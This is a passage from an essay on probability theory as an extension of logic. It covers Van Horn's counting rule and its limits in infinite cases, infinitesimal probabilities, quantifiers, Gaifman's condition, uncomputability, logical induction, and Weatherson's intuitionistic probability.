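Under the counting rule, every value is a ratio of two whole numbers. Suppose x and y are unknown numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and we want the probability that y is less than (1 − x)², given that y is less than x². No finite set of symbols can record x and y exactly. Van Horn follows Jaynes's recommendation to solve a finite version first, then see how the answer changes as the version becomes finer.

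We divide the range of x into n equal intervals, and the range of y likewise. The symbol a1 means that x is in its first interval, b1 means that y is in its first interval, and so on. Each pair like "a2 and b3" places the point in one small square. The premise is an "or" of the pairs whose squares lie roughly below the curve x², and the query does the same for the curve (1 − x)². The premise must also contain the information that exactly one of the a's and exactly one of the b's is true, which Van Horn does not mention here. Without it, x could be in many intervals at once, and the probability would approach 1 as n grows. With it, we only have to count squares:

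| n | Squares that fit the premise | Squares that also fit the query | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 303 | 63 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 3,343 | 793 | 0.24 |

The values approach 1/4. This is the area below both curves, 1/12, divided by the area below x², 1/3.

Constructing such a sequence for every problem would be tedious, and measure theory, the mathematics of size, makes it unnecessary. If we put all the propositional symbols in a fixed order, a truth assignment to all of them is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. A formula contains finitely many symbols, so it restricts only the beginning of the sequence. The set of sequences that satisfy the formula has a size equal to the share of possible beginnings it allows. For example, the set for s1 has size 1/2, and the set for "s1 and s2" has size 1/4. This notion of size extends in exactly one way to a much larger family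 of sets, including many that no formula describes.

We let the odd-numbered symbols stand for the binary digits of x and the even-numbered symbols for those of y. The first 20 symbols then locate the point (x, y) in a square with sides of 1/1024.

Van Horn's Theorem 26 connects these sets to the counting rule. For any query set and premise set in the larger family, where the premise set has a size above 0, there are formulas whose sets come as close as we like to these two. As the sets get closer, the probabilities that the counting rule gives for the formulas approach the size of the overlap divided by the size of the premise set. This limit can be irrational. For example, a random point in the unit square lies within distance 1 of a given corner with probability π/4.

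All formulas that approximate the two sets in this way lead to the same limit, but only for a fixed encoding. If we divide the range of x² instead of x into equal intervals, the limit in the example is 1/6. The limit therefore still depends on vocabulary, as the probabilities did in the water and wine paradox.

Van Horn considers this treatment of infinite problems incomplete. It does not handle premises of size 0. In a continuous version of the premise about swans, the hidden quantities determine whether each swan is white, so each additional swan halves the size of the premise set. With infinitely many swans, the size is 0 and the probability becomes 0 divided by 0. Unbounded ranges, such as all real numbers, need a different measure and a new version of the theorem. There is also no general way yet to construct the formulas for any probability distribution that a computer can calculate.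 Van Horn believes these problems have solutions.

In a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, a probability calculated as the limit of finite cases can depend on the order in which we add the tickets. If we add them in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, the probability that an even number wins approaches 1/2. If we add them in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers for each even one, it approaches 1/3. The premise that exactly one ticket wins does not favor either order.

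### Infinitesimal probabilities

Taking limits also breaks R4. As the lottery grows, the probabilities of "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 1 or 2 wins" both approach 0, the probability of a contradiction. The three statements have different values in every finite lottery with more than two tickets but the same value in the limit. The statement that x is exactly 1/2 also has probability 0, although nothing rules it out.

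Fiorillo and colleagues want to treat infinitely many possibilities equally without giving any of them a probability of zero. This is impossible with real numbers, so they use hyperrational numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal numbers and obey the usual rules of arithmetic.

In their system, the evidence for a statement is the number of indivisible possibilities that make it true. Its probability is that number divided by the total. If there are N tickets and N is infinite, each ticket has the infinitesimal probability 1/N, and these probabilities add up to 1. "Ticket 1 or 2 wins" has probability 2/N, and a contradiction has probability 0, so all three values differ, as R4 requires. Fiorillo and colleagues recommend an infinite N even for a coin, since a real coin can land in infinitely many ways. Heads then covers N/2 possibilities, and its probability is still one half because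 N cancels.

This solves the problem of zeros, but not the problem of order. Two infinite collections can both contain every ordinary whole number and still contain different shares of even numbers, so we must specify the collection to find the probability that an even number wins. Fiorillo and colleagues would make this choice when building the model that defines the possibilities, where they already think the main difficulty lies.

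They also claim that all well-defined sets are countable, even the set of points on a line, and that uncountable sets depend on the axiom of choice, a disputed principle of set theory. This is wrong, because Georg Cantor's proof that the real numbers are uncountable does not use the axiom. The usual construction of infinitesimal numbers does use it. Their solution for the lottery does not depend on these claims.

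### Relations and quantifiers

Predicate logic extends propositional logic with names for individuals, predicates for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay in his online book *Meaningness*, David Chapman argues that probability extends only propositional logic, which is far weaker. Propositional logic cannot derive "Socrates is mortal" from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", because it treats the three statements as unrelated symbols.

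According to Chapman, probability has the same weakness. A statistician might write that the probability of "boojum" given "snark" is 0.4, and rely on the reader to understand that both words refer to the same creature. This works for the properties of one thing but becomes unreliable for relations among several, as in "if a person is in a cave, there is probably a monster near that person". Chapman blames Jaynes for the belief that probability extends all of logic.

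Van Horn replied in July 2017 in a commentary he announced under the title *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?*. He agreed that probability does not extend predicate logic, and said he had thought this too obvious to mention. Jaynes did not know mathematical logic well and had not identified which logic he was extending. In Van Horn's view, we use predicate logic to build mathematical models of the world and reason about their properties.

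This concession matters little if there are finitely many individuals, because we can then replace "for all" with a long "and" and "there exists" with a long "or", as Van Horn does for Carnap's finite languages. Suppose there are three men and three children, with one symbol for each man and child, stating that the man is the child's father. The nine symbols have 512 truth assignments. "Every child has a father among the three" is true in 343 of them, and "one of the men is the father of every child" is true in 169. The counting rule therefore gives different probabilities to two sentences that differ only in the order of their quantifiers. To exclude assignments in which a child has two fathers, we have to add to the premise that no child has more than one.

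A commenter on *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* defended probability in the same way, arguing that if ten ravens and ten crows may each be black or white, a probability for each possible arrangement is enough, without quantifiers. Another commenter replied that nobody disputes this for small finite cases, but that it requires a new set of possibilities for every problem. Van Horn's single function partly answers this objection, because only the premise changes from one problem to the next.

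Chapman also claims that probability theory cannot tell us how evidence about individuals bears on a general law. In his example, the law is that every vertebrate has exactly one father. DNA tests give a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father and 0.99 that Harold is, and the probability that Arthur and Harold are the same creature is 0.01. The law can be true only if Arthur is not the father, Harold is not the father, or they are the same creature. Each of these has a probability of 0.01, so the probability of the law is at most 0.03. We need predicate logic to apply the law to Edward, but the laws of probability then give this bound.

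A statement like "the probability is 0.8 that 40 percent of snarks are boojums" puts a frequency inside a degree of belief. Chapman asks what the remaining 0.2 would mean. The hidden hypotheses that reproduced Carnap's c* suggest an answer for simple cases. There is one hypothesis for each possible frequency of boojums, and the remaining 0.2 is the total probability of the other frequencies. Halpern published an analysis in 1990 of languages that combine both kinds of probability with quantifiers, so Chapman's claim that nobody has a general theory of such mixtures is too strong. But no program can list all the valid sentences of these languages.

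### Gaifman's condition

If there are infinitely many swans, "all swans are white" becomes an infinitely long "and", which is not a formula of propositional logic. Haim Gaifman provided a rule for the probabilities of such sentences in 1964, and Gaifman and Snir (1982) use it as an axiom in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. The rule sets the probability of "all swans are white" to the limit of the probabilities of "swan 1 is white", "swans 1 and 2 are white", and so on. The probability of "some swan is white" is likewise the limit for longer and longer "or" statements.

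If every individual has a name, the probabilities of sentences without quantifiers then determine the probabilities of all other sentences. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, credits Gaifman, and later Dana Scott and Peter Krauss, with defining probabilistic consistency and consequence much as logicians define deductive consistency and consequence.

With Gaifman's condition, the counting rule also gives a single value to every quantified sentence when there is no premise. But many of these values are useless. If no premise connects the colours of different swans, the probability that the first n are all white is 1/2ⁿ, so the law that all swans are white has probability 0. A law with probability 0 cannot serve as a premise, because conditioning on it would mean dividing by 0. With infinitely many children, even the premise that each child has exactly one of the three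 men as a father has probability 0, since each child meets this condition in only three of eight cases.

### Why laws get probability zero

Making the swans probabilistically dependent does not always give the law a positive probability. The law still has probability 0 under Carnap's c*, because the probability that the next swan is white rises too slowly as white swans are observed. The probability that all swans are white is the probability that the first is white, times the probability that the second is white given that the first is, and so on forever. Let the doubt at each step be the probability that the next swan is not white, given that all the previous ones were. If no doubt equals 1, the infinite product is positive exactly when the doubts have a finite sum. After k white swans, the doubt under c* is 1/(k+2). The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so the product is 0.

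Jeffreys's method gives the law that all swans are white an initial probability of one half. After k white swans, the probability that the next one is not white is 1/(k+2)². The sum of these probabilities, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., is finite, and the probabilities that each successive swan is white multiply to one half, the law's initial probability.

Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, keeps Carnap's approach but adds a rule that adjusts the inductive method in response to the evidence. An infinite run of white swans then has a positive probability. This requires the probability that the next swan is not white to shrink quickly enough, as white swans accumulate, for the sum of these probabilities over the whole run to be finite.

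Gaifman and Snir describe giving a consistent sentence probability 0 as a kind of dogmatism, and prove that giving positive values to wider classes of consistent sentences requires probability functions that are harder to define. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) lists several demands, including that evidence can confirm universal laws, and proves that some probability functions meet all of them. Unlike Van Horn's theorem, it does not single out one function. The function that extends the counting rule to quantified sentences breaks R4, so keeping R4 for these sentences by avoiding zeros means giving up the counting rule.

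### Values that no program can calculate

A program can calculate Van Horn's plausibility function by listing the truth assignments. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every sentence of predicate logic, whether it is valid. A function that met R1 and R4 for quantified sentences would give the top value to all the valid sentences and only those, so no program could calculate it.

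The problem is worse for languages that include arithmetic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's conditions that an inductive logic should have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that are accessible, ideally to a computer. They consider functions that give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and satisfy Gaifman's condition. No formula of arithmetic can define such a function. If one did, we could define arithmetical truth as having probability 1, but Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truths. Since arithmetic can define everything that a program can calculate, no program can calculate these probabilities either.

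Gaifman and Snir avoided the problem by calling a probability function definable if its values on the simplest empirical sentences are definable. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain almost no arithmetic, and arithmetic was the reason for using a rich language. Their own framework requires probability 1 only for provable sentences, not for every true one. Some of the resulting functions are definable, but no program can calculate them.

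### Reasoners who have not finished their logic

In propositional logic, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. R1 requires equivalent statements to have the same value, even if nobody has noticed that they are equivalent. For example, a propositional formula can express that two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to a particular 200-digit number. If that number is prime, the formula is a contradiction, and its value must be "certainly false" even before anyone has tested the number. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience, and Greco's objection to regularity was also about it.

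The counting rule requires even more, because we have to know how many assignments satisfy a formula. With 100 symbols there are about 10³⁰ assignments. There are better methods than listing them all, but nobody has found one that is fast for all formulas. The problem is #P-complete ("sharp-P-complete"), a notion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979. A fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem of counting solutions that are easy to check individually.

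Counting satisfying assignments can be hard even when deduction is easy. If every condition in a premise is an "or" of two symbols or their negations, we can quickly find a satisfying assignment and check whether a given symbol follows, but counting all the satisfying assignments is still #P-complete. For such premises, the extended logic is much harder to use than classical logic, unless someone finds a fast method that works for all of them.

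A defender of R1 can reply that entailment is just as demanding. X entails A whether or not anyone has noticed, and we don't blame classical logic for this. On this view, the plausibility function is a standard for correct answers. This reply defends the theorem, but it leaves out people who have to judge a statement before they have worked out its logical relations. A mathematician who finds a conjecture plausible after testing a million cases makes no mistake by giving it a value short of certainty, even if it later turns out to be a theorem.

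In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a theory for imperfect reasoners. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible for a particular person at a particular time. Someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without having put the two together. Until they do, "not B" remains possible for them, and they may reasonably give B a probability below 1. Logical work then changes probabilities much as new observations do. The theory describes ordinary reasoners well, but it gives little guidance on which probabilities they should assign before they have done that work.

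*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, addresses that question with an algorithm that gives every statement in a mathematical language a price between 0 and 1. The algorithm revises the prices each day while a separate program searches for proofs. We can think of each price as the cost of a contract that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The main condition is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

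This condition implies that the prices converge and that their limits obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program can write out a series of theorems, their prices approach 1 without waiting for the proofs, however long those are. If no efficient strategy can predict some series of distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 1/10.

On any day, two equivalent statements may have different prices, so R1 holds only in the limit. Different versions of the algorithm also reach different prices, so the condition doesn't determine a unique answer. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, but it shows that a reasonable standard need not assume logical omniscience.

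### Logics without excluded middle

Van Horn's theorem also depends on classical logic. Colyvan's objection to Cox's second requirement applies to R1 as well, because R1 treats "A or not A" as equivalent to any other certain truth. Van Horn avoids this objection by extending only classical logic. As a result, someone who doubts classical logic in some area, perhaps because the statements there are vague, has no reason yet to accept the counting rule in that area.

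In intuitionistic logic, we may assert "A or B" only if we can establish A or establish B, so we may be unable to assert "A or not A" (excluded middle) when A is an open question. Van Horn's derivation of the counting rule does not work in this logic because it uses excluded middle. To turn "a or b" into a three-ticket lottery, he has to divide the cases in which a is true into those where b is true and those where it is not.

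Brian Weatherson showed in 2003 that there can still be a theory of probability for intuitionistic logic. His rules are close to the usual ones:

- A contradiction has probability 0 and a theorem has probability 1.
- If A entails B, B is at least as probable as A.
- The probabilities of A and B add up to the probability of "A or B" plus that of "A and B".

But the theorems in question are those of intuitionistic logic. Since A and "not A" cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to the probability of "A or not A", which may be less than 1. We could therefore give life around Sirius a probability of 0.1 and its absence a probability of 0.2.

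This gives Shafer much of what he wanted from belief functions, while keeping the addition rule. A commenter on Van Horn's reply to Chapman at Bayesium Analytics argued that intuitionistic logic shows why a single number per statement is a bad idea. Weatherson's theory supports only part of that argument. Each statement has a single number, but the number for A no longer fixes the number for "not A", so we need both to describe our view of the question.

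Weatherson defends his rules with an argument about bets that pay only when someone finds out the answer. If nobody ever learns whether there is life around Sirius, a bet on life and a bet against it both go unpaid, so it makes sense to pay little for either. Classical logic can express this too. Let l stand for "there is life around Sirius", e for "someone will establish that there is life" and g for "someone will establish that there is none". The premise is "if e then l" and "if g then not l". Four truth assignments satisfy it, so the counting rule gives l a probability of 1/2, and e and g a probability of 1/4 each. The low values that suit the bets are the probabilities of e and g, not those of l and "not l". So when a question has a factual answer, we can keep excluded middle and still be cautious about what anyone will find out. The case for a different logic is stronger for vague statements,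 where there may be no fact to find.
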